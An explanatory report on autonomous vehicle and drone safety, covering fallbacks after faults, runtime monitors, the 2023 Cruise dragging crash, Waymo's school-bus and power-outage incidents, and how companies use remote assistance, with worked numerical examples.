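### Why a fix may miss the next closure

Engineers usually develop a fix from known cases of a car entering a closed road. They can replay recordings of these cases, change the software until the car stays out, and add the recordings to the tests for every future release. This protects well against the same closure. But cones, barrels, flares, a parked fire engine or an officer's raised hand can all close a road, and a car that has learned to avoid one of these may not recognise the others. Each means that somebody with authority has closed the road, which no sensor measures directly.

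The 13 entries before the June remedy also provided less information than 13 independent entries would have, because they happened on only three days. A rule devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If three of 13 independent entries had each been the only one of its kind, the estimate would be 3/13, or 23%. But if the 13 entries involved only three closures, each of a different kind, the estimate would be 3/3, or 100%. That estimate is far too crude to use as a forecast, but three dissimilar closures give no reason to expect the next one to resemble any of them.

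A change elsewhere in the software can undo a fix. The new prediction method, for example, disrupted behaviour around school buses that had previously caused no trouble. Engineers therefore have to retest the whole planner after each release, even if they changed only the forecasts.

A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as the company moved into more complex driving environments. According to The Straits Times, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries and said its technology outperforms comparable human drivers.

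This view has some support. Waymo's own monitoring found the first school-bus case, and its engineers corrected the cause before the recall. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and improperly pass school buses, and Waymo reviewed how often they pass buses improperly before it decided on the 2025 recall. But 11 entries without a collision are weak evidence that entries are harmless. Even if each entry had an independent 24% chance of a collision, 11 entries would produce no collisions about one time in 20. A low overall injury rate doesn't show that entries are harmless either, because cars spend so little time near road crews that even a serious danger to workers might barely affect the rate.

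A stronger test of the next remedy would keep some kinds of closure hidden from the engineers who write the software. They could develop it with cones, barrels and ramp signs, for example, and a separate team could test it with flares, a rolling police roadblock and a closure missing from every data feed.

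## What the vehicle does when it detects a fault

Under Waymo's rule, a car should slow down when it may already be in a construction zone. Unmanned vehicles need fallbacks for their own faults as well as for road problems like this one.

### From a fault to a safe stop

A fallback usually has four steps. The software detects a fault, isolates the affected part and switches to a reduced mode that works without it. If the trip cannot continue, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition.

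A fault is easiest to detect when a component stops working altogether. In A1, the car that won a Korean driverless competition in 2012, a management program checked for a regular "life signal" from each module and backed up any critical module that failed. Taş and colleagues report that this prevented some accidents. If a module sends ten signals a second and the program waits for three missed signals, detection takes 0.3 s, during which a car at 29 m/s travels 8.7 m. A standby module that runs all the time can take over at once, but one that takes 2 s to start leaves the car without that function for another 58 m.

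A module can also keep running but send wrong values. The monitor on Shelley, an autonomous race car, checked for values outside their proper range and for logical errors. Audi's research car Jack compared its map and positioning data with its sensor data, and went into a safe state when they disagreed. If the software can trace a fault to one camera, the car can carry on with its other sensors. Otherwise it has to treat every component that could be responsible as unreliable.

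A vehicle in a reduced mode often drives more slowly. Suppose a car loses its long-range lidar, and its other sensors recognise obstacles reliably only up to 40 m away. If it starts braking after a 0.5 s delay and slows at 6 m/s², it can stop within 40 m at speeds up to about 19 m/s (43 mph), so that becomes its speed limit.

Much of the research on fallbacks assumes that the software detects a fault as soon as it starts. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that real faults are often gradual or ambiguous, as when a sensor slowly drifts out of calibration. The vehicle may then react late, or keep switching between its normal and reduced modes. Some newer designs instead widen the safety margin as the software becomes less certain. This avoids abrupt switching, but the margin is too small if the software underestimates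 its uncertainty.

The last step can work with very few sensors. Zheng and colleagues describe a "blind safe stop", in which a car that has lost all outside positioning stops using only its wheel-speed and steering sensors. The car may drift out of its lane while stopping. If its heading is wrong by 0.3 degrees and it brakes at 3 m/s² from 29 m/s, it travels 140 m and ends up 0.73 m to one side, just within the 0.8 m of space on each side of a 2 m wide car centred in a 3.6 m lane. Braking twice as hard halves the drift but gives the driver behind less time to react.

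Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" is only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, another action might carry less risk.

### Fallbacks for different vehicles

The best fallback depends on where the vehicle can safely wait and which parts still work. Pulling over gets a car out of traffic, but the car needs working sensors on that side to check that the space is free. If those sensors have failed, stopping in its lane may be safer on a quiet street, though not on a motorway.

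| Vehicle | Usual fallbacks | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Pull over, or stop in the lane | It hits something while pulling over, or another vehicle runs into it |
| Multirotor drone | Hover, return home or land | The battery runs out, or something blocks the way home or the landing place |
| Fixed-wing drone | Circle at a set place, then fly home | The fuel or battery runs out before the link returns |
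| Boat | Hold position, or anchor in shallow water | Without power or a position fix, it drifts |
| Submersible | Float to the surface | It comes up under ice or a ship |
| Mars rover | Stop and wait for instructions | It loses time, and dust on its solar panels may cut its power |

Many drones return home automatically if they lose their radio link. A typical drone climbs to a preset height, flies straight back to its take-off point, and lands. This requires a position estimate, which jamming can remove along with the link. It also requires enough battery for the return flight. A drone with an airspeed of 15 m/s and a 5 m/s wind behind it covers 3 km in 150 s, but needs 300 s to fly back. If it turns round with half its battery left, it comes down 1.5 km short. The take-off point may also be the wrong place to land. If the drone took off from a boat that has since sailed at 5 m/s for ten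 minutes, the stored point is 3 km from the boat, over open water.

A different return-to-home failure occurred near Young Harris, Georgia, on 6 May 2021. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the accident describes a DJI Matrice 300 on a demonstration flight beside a prison. The drone's software kept it out of a restricted zone around the prison and a 66-foot (20 m) buffer around that zone. The pilot did not know about the zone and had set the home point inside the buffer. When he told the drone to return, it stopped at the edge of the buffer, 56 feet from home, and hovered about 7 feet above the ground over a parked vehicle. It could not land with the vehicle beneath it, and the buffer prevented it from moving elsewhere.

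The drone did not respond to manual commands while it was in return-home mode. The pilot left that mode four times but reactivated it within seconds each time. He then grabbed the landing gear and tried to pull out the batteries, and a propeller badly injured his hand.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's decision to hold the drone, which is fair because he could have landed it manually. But two sensible rules, to stay out of the zone and not to land on vehicles, together left the drone with no permitted way to finish its fallback. Another option, such as flying back to the last clear spot it had crossed, might have allowed it to finish.

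A drone that is returning home can also collide with other aircraft, so somebody, or some sensor, still has to watch for them. On 21 September 2017, a DJI Phantom 4 collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter at about 300 feet near Staten Island, New York. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the operator had pressed the return-home button about a minute earlier, and the drone had turned towards its take-off point. He lost the signal, assumed that the drone would come back by itself and waited for about 30 minutes. The NTSB (2017) blamed his decision to fly the drone out of sight, where he could not see and avoid the helicopter.

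### How a runtime monitor works

A runtime monitor guards against errors in the vehicle's own planner. On each pass of the control loop, the complex planner proposes a command. A simple checker predicts where that command would take the vehicle and tests whether the vehicle could still stay safe from there. If it could, the vehicle carries out the command. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over, which may only brake in the lane.

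Testing one proposal is easier than finding a good one, so the checker can be small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. The planner can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Shelley's monitor ran on separate hardware, and its engineers wrote it in a different programming language from the rest of the software, so the same programming mistake was less likely to appear in both. Because the car drove where there were no obstacles, the fallback only had to keep it on the road until it stopped.

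Many checkers use a barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here h is the safety margin, which is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit, dh/dt is its rate of change, and α is a constant the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. After t seconds it is still at least h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is the starting margin, so a margin that starts above zero stays above zero.

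If a small robot heads straight for a wall at speed v, its distance h from the wall changes at the rate dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at up to 2 m/s when it is 4 m away and 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. If the planner commands 3 m/s at 4 m, the checker cuts the speed to 2 m/s. A robot that starts 4 m away and always travels at this limit is about 1.5 m from the wall after 2 s and 0.5 m after 4 s.

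This version assumes that the vehicle can slow down as quickly as the condition demands. Following the limit requires a deceleration of αv, which is only 1 m/s² for the robot at 2 m/s but 14.5 m/s² for a car at 29 m/s. That is more than twice the 6 m/s² of firm braking. For a car, the margin therefore has to include the braking distance:

h = D − v²/2a

where D is the distance to the wall and a is the hardest braking available. If the car brakes at a rate b, D shrinks at v while the braking distance shrinks at vb/a. The barrier condition then becomes

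b ≥ a(1 − αh/v)

The table applies it to a car travelling at 20 m/s, with a = 6 m/s² and α = 0.5, ignoring the delay before the brakes act.

| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 93 m | 60 m | None |
| 73 m | 40 m | None, but the car may not speed up |
| 53 m | 20 m | 3 m/s² |
| 33 m | 0 m | 6 m/s² |

A larger α makes the monitor step in later and more abruptly. With α = 1, the car could hold its speed until it was 53 m from the wall. The software runs the check at intervals, so Zheng and colleagues express the condition as a limit on how much of the margin the vehicle may use up between checks. At ten checks a second, an α of 0.5 lets the vehicle use up about 5% of the margin between checks.

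Some monitors alter the planner's command as little as possible, as in the robot example. Others leave the command unchanged until the margin falls below a set buffer, then hand over to the backup. Zheng and colleagues say advanced designs typically combine the two, making small corrections for small deviations and handing over in emergencies.

### What a monitor cannot catch

A monitor protects only against dangers that its sensors detect and its model of the vehicle includes. If a robot's lidar measures through a glass door 4 m away to a wall 10 m away, the monitor calculates a margin of 10 m, which is correct for the wall, and allows a speed of 5 m/s, so the robot hits the door.

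The model can be wrong even when the sensors are right. Suppose the car in the table is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s². It needs 100 m to stop, but the monitor doesn't restrict it until it is 73 m from the wall. Even if it then braked as hard as the ice allowed, it would hit the wall at about 10 m/s. Zheng and colleagues also use an icy road as an example and stress that the danger is greatest when neither the planner nor the monitor has a model of the ice.

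The margin can also disappear suddenly. A car at 10 m/s needs 8.3 m to brake to a stop. If a child steps out 8 m ahead, h drops below zero and the car cannot stop in time. To prevent this, the monitor's model has to include children who might be hidden.

A checker that tests only for collisions would let a car drive between two cones into a closed lane. Zheng and colleagues call this problem a "verification gap". Engineers can prove that a vehicle will respect a physical limit, given certain assumptions, but they have no comparable proof that it has interpreted a scene correctly.

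If a monitor corrects every mistake a learning planner makes during training, it may hide the planner's weaknesses, and the planner may never learn to avoid those mistakes.

### Backup trajectories

A backup can take over only if there is still a safe way to stop, so some planners compute one in advance. In each planning cycle, the software accepts a new plan only if it has also found and checked a path from that plan to a safe stop. If the search fails, the vehicle keeps following the last accepted plan and, if necessary, takes that plan's stopping path. One failed search is therefore harmless if the surroundings change as the software expected.

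This approach prepares for trouble but changes course only once trouble appears. Zheng and colleagues contrast this reactive planning with proactive planning, in which the software prepares a separate plan for each way the situation might develop. The plans all begin with the same movements, and the vehicle chooses between them when it has more information.

For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 40 m from a point where an oncoming vehicle may turn across its path. With a 0.5 s delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 26 m to stop, so it can hold its speed for another 0.9 s. It must then brake unless it is clear that the other driver will not turn. Slowing gently at 2 m/s² from the start extends the time available to about 1.8 s. The car loses a little speed but may avoid a hard stop.

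Checking that a plan stays safe whatever nearby vehicles do takes more computation as traffic increases. If each vehicle has two possible actions, three vehicles produce eight combinations and ten produce 1,024. Planners usually discard some combinations to save time, and they may discard the one that occurs.

Researchers mostly use reactive methods to handle faults inside the vehicle, and increasingly use proactive ones to deal with other road users. Zheng and colleagues find gaps in both. Many methods for planning a safe stop assume that other road users obey the traffic rules, so the stop could provoke a collision with someone who doesn't. Backup paths also need to allow for brakes and steering that have reached their limits, and for unreliable fault signals. Researchers rarely connect the mathematical definition of a safe stop with regulators' definitions, or examine how the fallback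 depends on the perception software that may have caused the problem.

The review also calls for common tests. Collisions are too rare to be a sufficient measure, so it recommends recording how close a vehicle came to failure and how long it took to stop safely after a fault.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman about 20 feet (6 m) while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman reconstructs the crash from reports by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

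The woman was crossing against a pedestrian signal when oncoming traffic made her stop in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and knocked her into the robotaxi's path. She entered its lane 0.78 s before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking at that moment, but it braked later, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped.

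Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed on 7 November, explains that collision-detection software determined whether the car pulled over or stayed where it was after a crash, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In the crash that prompted the recall, the software wrongly identified a side impact, which caused the car to pull over. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and reached 7.7 mph with a woman underneath it.

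Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. But Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the narrow sense, so a monitor that checked only for such failures would have had nothing to detect.

A different check ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a front wheel spin. The software never identified a person under the car, but it treated the wheel slip as a fault in the car's motion and stopped the car 8.8 s after the impact. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

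The car had enough evidence to stay where it was. It had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 s before it hit her, and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. If dragging someone is 10,000 times as harmful as blocking a lane for a few minutes, a car should stay put whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds 0.01%. The probability is far higher than that after a car hits a probable pedestrian who then disappears from view. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then, so even a short wait would have helped.

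Stopped Cruise cars had often blocked traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that public criticism may have encouraged a design that moved off quickly. But NHTSA warned in its recall notice that moving after a crash can worsen an injury or cause another collision.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that the updated version would have kept the car stationary. In its filing, Cruise described a problem that could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". But according to Koopman, the woman was at least partly on the car's bonnet before it ran over her. A correction for people lying in the road might not cover someone who ends up under the car in another way. Koopman proposes a broader rule that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it.

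### A contingency landing at Pendleton

On 21 February 2025, Amazon tested Safe Contingent Land, a fallback meant to bring its MK30 delivery drone down safely if it met a problem while climbing away after a delivery. The test took place at Pendleton, Oregon, where two MK30s had shut down in mid-air two months earlier. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the test, the team placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30.

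The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, as it should have. It hit the cart on the way down and came to rest on the ground beside it. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. Nobody was hurt. Amazon reported no mechanical fault, and the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle.

The drone descended to avoid a danger above it and came down on another hazard. The NTSB does not explain the second climb. The software may have failed to detect the landing, which would be the reverse of the December error, or the impact may have disturbed the drone's estimate of its own motion. The test was useful in one respect, because it exposed the problem at a test range rather than in a customer's garden.

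### San Francisco's power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Many of Waymo's cars stopped, although the cars themselves had no fault. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

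Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. During a large power failure, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and the checks had worked in smaller power failures.

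Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one car at one junction, but the power failure triggered it across the city, and the stopped cars added to the congestion. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This shows that the basic rule usually worked, but the company did not publish how many cars got stuck or for how long, so the failure rate cannot be calculated from this figure. Waymo also attributes the gridlock mainly to the dark signals, which is plausible because human drivers had to cope with them too.

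Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately. A car at the back of a queue cannot pull over until the one in front has moved, even if its own fallback works well.

Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Three days later, Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the company would update its software to give cars information about regional power failures, so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. The update should reduce the number of cars that stop to request guidance, but only if the information reaches them. A disaster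 that cut off the mobile network as well as the power could leave cars waiting in the road, unable to receive guidance or an order to park.

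## Human override and remote assistance

During San Francisco's power failure, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its remote staff could answer them. Remote help is one of five ways people intervene in an autonomous vehicle's movements.

| Intervention | Who starts it | What the person sees | Who controls the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver aboard | The driver, sometimes after an alert from the vehicle | The road itself | The driver, after taking over |
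| Remote assistance | Usually the vehicle | Camera images, often with the vehicle's proposed path | The vehicle |
| Remote driving | Remote staff, usually after other help has failed | Camera images that are slightly out of date | The remote driver, within limits in the software |
| Emergency stop | A passenger, a remote worker or a test-range officer | Anything from the view out of the window to a dot on a map | The vehicle, which makes a preset stop, or nobody if the command cuts the power |
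| Directions from police or rescuers | The officer | The whole scene, but not the vehicle's plan | The vehicle, if its software interprets the direction correctly |

A vehicle with a safety driver is not strictly unmanned, but companies usually test with one before they let the vehicle travel alone. Some arrangements fall between these two stages. In January 2026, Tesla appeared to have staff follow its robotaxis in a second car, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

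An emergency stop requires the least information, since the person only has to decide that something is wrong. The designer decides in advance how the vehicle responds. A passenger who smells smoke wants the car to stop at once, while one who feels ill can wait for a lay-by, but with a single button the car responds the same way to both. Cutting a drone's motors keeps it from flying on towards a crowd but endangers anyone underneath.

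Police officers and firefighters often know the most about an emergency scene, but they cannot tell whether a driverless car has registered their signals. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones.

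A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin would give emergency workers a hotline that companies must answer within 30 seconds. It would also let officials order vehicles to keep out of an area, with two minutes to comply. A car at 30 mph travels about 1.6 km in two minutes, so the order would mostly help with cars still some distance away. A car already at the scene would still have to respond to the officer in front of it.

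### Where advice ends and driving begins

In remote driving, a distant person directly controls steering, braking and speed. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies whether they allowed this, and six replied that they did not. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's staff can only give its driverless trucks information or advice, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

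Motional's letter describes a typical exchange. A car meets unusual traffic controls where passengers are getting in and out, stops, and sends a remote worker a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The car carries out the plan only if its sensors show that the manoeuvre is safe.

Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, staff can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary. Tesla says remote driving lets staff promptly move a badly placed car instead of waiting for somebody to reach it. Staff can also "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards.

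Waymo has a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A remote worker can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo says it has never used the tool outside training and does not count it as remote driving.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) argued in its original letters that the difference between driving a vehicle and giving it specific directions can be hard to discern. This is true when choosing a path, since a remote worker who draws a line around an obstacle largely decides where the car goes. The difference is clearer if a child runs into the road, because a car under remote assistance has to brake by itself, while in remote driving the distant person may have to react.

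### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that had stopped to pick up students in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), video shows that the Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop.

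Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car and the vehicle behind it then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and nobody crashed.

The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not explain the worker's answer. The question's wording may have contributed, because it covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. If the worker had only a still picture, it might have been taken between flashes of the lights. The worker might also have thought the way was open because four vehicles had already gone past.

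Markey's staff later asked whether the worker held a US driving licence and whether the images had arrived late. Novi is one of Waymo's US centres, so overseas staffing does not explain the error. A network delay also probably did not cause it, because neither the bus nor the car was moving.

Two months earlier, Waymo had finished installing an update meant to keep its cars from driving on too soon after stopping for school buses, but violations continued. On 12 January the car waited until remote assistance answered. Without that answer, it might have kept waiting until the bus retracted its stop arms.

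The school district had already asked Waymo to stop operating while the district's buses were running. CBS News reports in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that, according to the district, Waymo refused. Waymo said its performance had materially improved since the software update and was better than that of human drivers around school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria should determine when a company suspends operations, and whether outsiders should help decide. He also suggests putting safety drivers back in the cars or using bus-tracking data to avoid the buses.

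### When a vehicle should reject advice

In response to Markey's inquiry, Interiano writes that Aurora's system would not accept an unsafe recommendation, and Nuro says it designed its system to override risky inputs. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Tesla describes limits on what its staff can command, but does not explicitly promise in its letter that the car would reject bad advice.

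These assurances are most convincing when the vehicle can measure the danger itself. Motional's example is an object in the proposed path. In Waymo's, the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the path that a remote worker had suggested. In Austin, the way past the bus may have been physically clear, in which case a check for collisions alone would have found nothing wrong. The car's request concerned what the scene meant, which its software had failed to determine.

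The car could still have combined the answer with its own estimate. Suppose its software put the probability that the signals were active at 90%, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a "No" lowers the probability to about 8%. If driving past an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should wait whenever the probability exceeds about 1%, so it should wait here despite the "No".

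With these numbers, the car should accept a "No" only if its own estimate was below about 50%. It can accept a "Yes" much more readily, because a mistaken "Yes" causes only a short wait.

The car could also ask a second worker. If that worker independently answered "No", the probability would fall to about 0.1%, low enough for the car to drive on. But two workers who look at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. A differently worded question, or a view from another camera, would make the second answer more independent.

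A vehicle that rejects too much human advice benefits little from remote assistance. If the software assumed a 90% chance that any parked school bus had active signals, the car would ignore remote assistants who correctly said the signals were off, and it could wait behind an empty bus all morning. It needs another option, such as taking a different route or calling nearby staff.

The Austin case shows that a vehicle can follow bad advice, but not how often this happens. Waymo's letter is dated 17 February, five weeks after the incident. Markey had asked for details of any crash or near miss to which remote assistance contributed, but Waymo declined to provide them, citing confidentiality. Only Motional stated outright that it had had no such incidents.

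### Seven companies' answers

Senator Edward J. Markey's office published *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026. Markey was already calling for tighter rules, and his staff relied mainly on the companies' letters and follow-up messages, which cannot show how well the systems work in practice. The table combines information from the letters with the delays given in the report.

| Company | Where the remote staff work | One-way delay | Remote driving |
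|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
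| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

None of the seven companies disclosed how often its vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that companies count such events differently, so the numbers could be misleading. Waymo said that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before a worker answers, and that the raw number therefore doesn't show how well the cars drive. Several also cited trade secrets.

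Waymo's argument about raw numbers is reasonable, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would separate questions the car resolved by itself from those in which a person made a difference. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, explains the secrecy less charitably. Futurism quotes her as saying that disclosure would show "how not-capable these systems really are".

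Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. The company credits better lane changes and avoidance. This suggests that its cars have improved at handling these obstacles, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of request became more common.

The companies argue more broadly that their vehicles drive themselves and can stop safely if nobody answers. Waymo adds that the auditing firm TÜV SÜD examined its remote assistance in 2025, including training and daily work at one site, and confirmed that it followed the industry's recommended practice. An audit of procedures is useful evidence about training and security, but it does not measure how often workers give wrong answers or how often the cars act on them.

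Senator Edward J. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and announced that he would introduce legislation on where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### From delay to distance

Network delay affects a remote driver twice, because video takes time to arrive and commands take time to return. In 300 ms, a car travels 1.3 m at 10 mph and 8.7 m at 65 mph. If each delay is 300 ms, the driver reacts in 1 s and the car brakes at 6 m/s², a car at 10 mph stops about 8.8 m after a pedestrian steps out, compared with 6.1 m without network delay. At 65 mph, it needs about 117 m instead of 99 m.

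Tesla's speed limit therefore improves safety more than a faster network could. But 8.8 m is still too far if the pedestrian is standing just in front of the car. Tesla's letter does not specify whether the car would brake by itself while a person is driving it remotely. Delay also makes steering harder, because a driver who has not yet seen the effect of one correction may add another.

Citing a study of remote driving, Markey's staff wrote in their February letters that a 300 ms delay "can reduce driving performance". Their March report cites the same study for the stronger claim that such a delay can make remote driving dangerous. The report acknowledges that no research has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Tesla, the company to which the study applies most directly, gave no figure for its delay.

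In remote assistance, the time a person takes to study the scene usually matters more than network delay. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 0.4 m in 300 ms, but 14 m while a worker spends 10 s deciding. The car therefore has to check the path again before it moves, however fast the connection is. Waymo's extra 100 ms of delay to the Philippines makes little difference to a stationary car that is waiting several seconds for a reply. Markey's concerns about foreign law and the security of overseas centres do not depend on the delay.

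### Seventy workers for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, when the company had 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars. The workers answer individual requests rather than watching the cars continuously, and return to a pool between requests.

Waymo does not publish the number of requests, so the following figures are only illustrative. If each car makes one request an hour and each request takes 30 s, the average number of busy workers is

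3,000 × 30/3,600 = 25

With Waymo's 70 workers on duty, almost every request gets a worker immediately. If requests rise tenfold, the same calculation gives 250 busy workers, far more than the current 70.

The 70 workers can answer only 140 requests a minute. Suppose the surge affects the whole fleet, and each car drives for an average of six minutes between requests and waits in the road for every answer. The queue then grows until about 2,100 of the 3,000 cars are waiting, each for about 15 minutes. The queue would be much shorter if the cars could resolve most requests without a worker. But even a surge confined to a third of the fleet would need 100 workers.

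The real limit may be lower than 70, because Waymo trains workers for particular kinds of request and assigns each request to someone certified to handle it. Only a specialised team in the US handles collisions and police, and responding to a collision takes far longer than 30 s. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a worker in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

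A company can hire more staff for emergencies, but most of them would be idle on an ordinary day. Zoox also controls demand by monitoring how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, making fewer robotaxis available or transferring requests to another centre. This works best if the company acts early, since cars already on the road may need help to leave it.

### Attention and over-trust

Adding people does not help if they stop paying attention. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that people watching a pointer move around a dial in small steps missed more of its occasional double steps after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) applies this kind of result to automation. It argues that automating most of a job leaves the person to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, while the skills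 needed to take over fade from lack of practice.

A safety driver's job gets harder as the vehicle improves, because long periods without errors encourage the driver to trust it. Suppose a test car makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and its safety driver covers 100 miles a day. The driver then has to intervene on about one working day in 100.

The safety driver in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB linked her distraction to complacency about the automation. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one.

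Even a willing driver needs time to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume driving when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. A car at 29 m/s travels 58 m in 2 seconds and about 750 m in 26 seconds.

*Take Over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared warnings given 5 s and 7 s before a simulated obstacle. Drivers with less warning reacted sooner but generally made poorer decisions. A designer who measures only the time until a driver touches the wheel could therefore mistake a hasty takeover for a good one.

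Remote workers who answer requests avoid some of the boredom of constant monitoring, but they join each scene after it has begun. A safety driver will have seen a school bus slow down and open its doors, while a remote worker may have only a few seconds of video. Waymo measures its workers on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures its workers on successful completion and speed. Speed targets help keep queues short, but they may discourage workers from asking for another view.

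The companies also manage fatigue in different ways. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from their desks. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, in shifts of under eight hours. Waymo lets tired workers log out and reassigns their tasks. None of the letters includes error rates by hour of the shift, which would help show whether these rules work.

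Over-trust can also affect people who approve a vehicle's plans. If 99% of proposed plans are good, a worker who approves everything will be right 99% of the time but catch none of the bad ones, so an ordinary accuracy score would hardly reveal the problem. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images, and a company could test its workers by adding recorded scenes with known bad plans to their queue. The company would have to make sure that none of these test plans reached a real vehicle.

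### Jammed drones and human judgement over weapons

A jammed radio link cuts a drone off from remote assistance. A civilian drone can follow its usual lost-link routine, but the designer of an armed drone also has to decide whether an attack should continue after the operator loses contact.

In Ukraine, both sides heavily jam each other's drones. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which is immune to radio jamming but can snag or break. With others, the operator selects a target on the screen, and software steers the drone towards it if the link drops. If a drone flying at 25 m/s loses contact 300 m from its target, nobody can call off the attack in the last 12 s. The software may follow the selected vehicle correctly and still hit an ambulance that has pulled up beside it.

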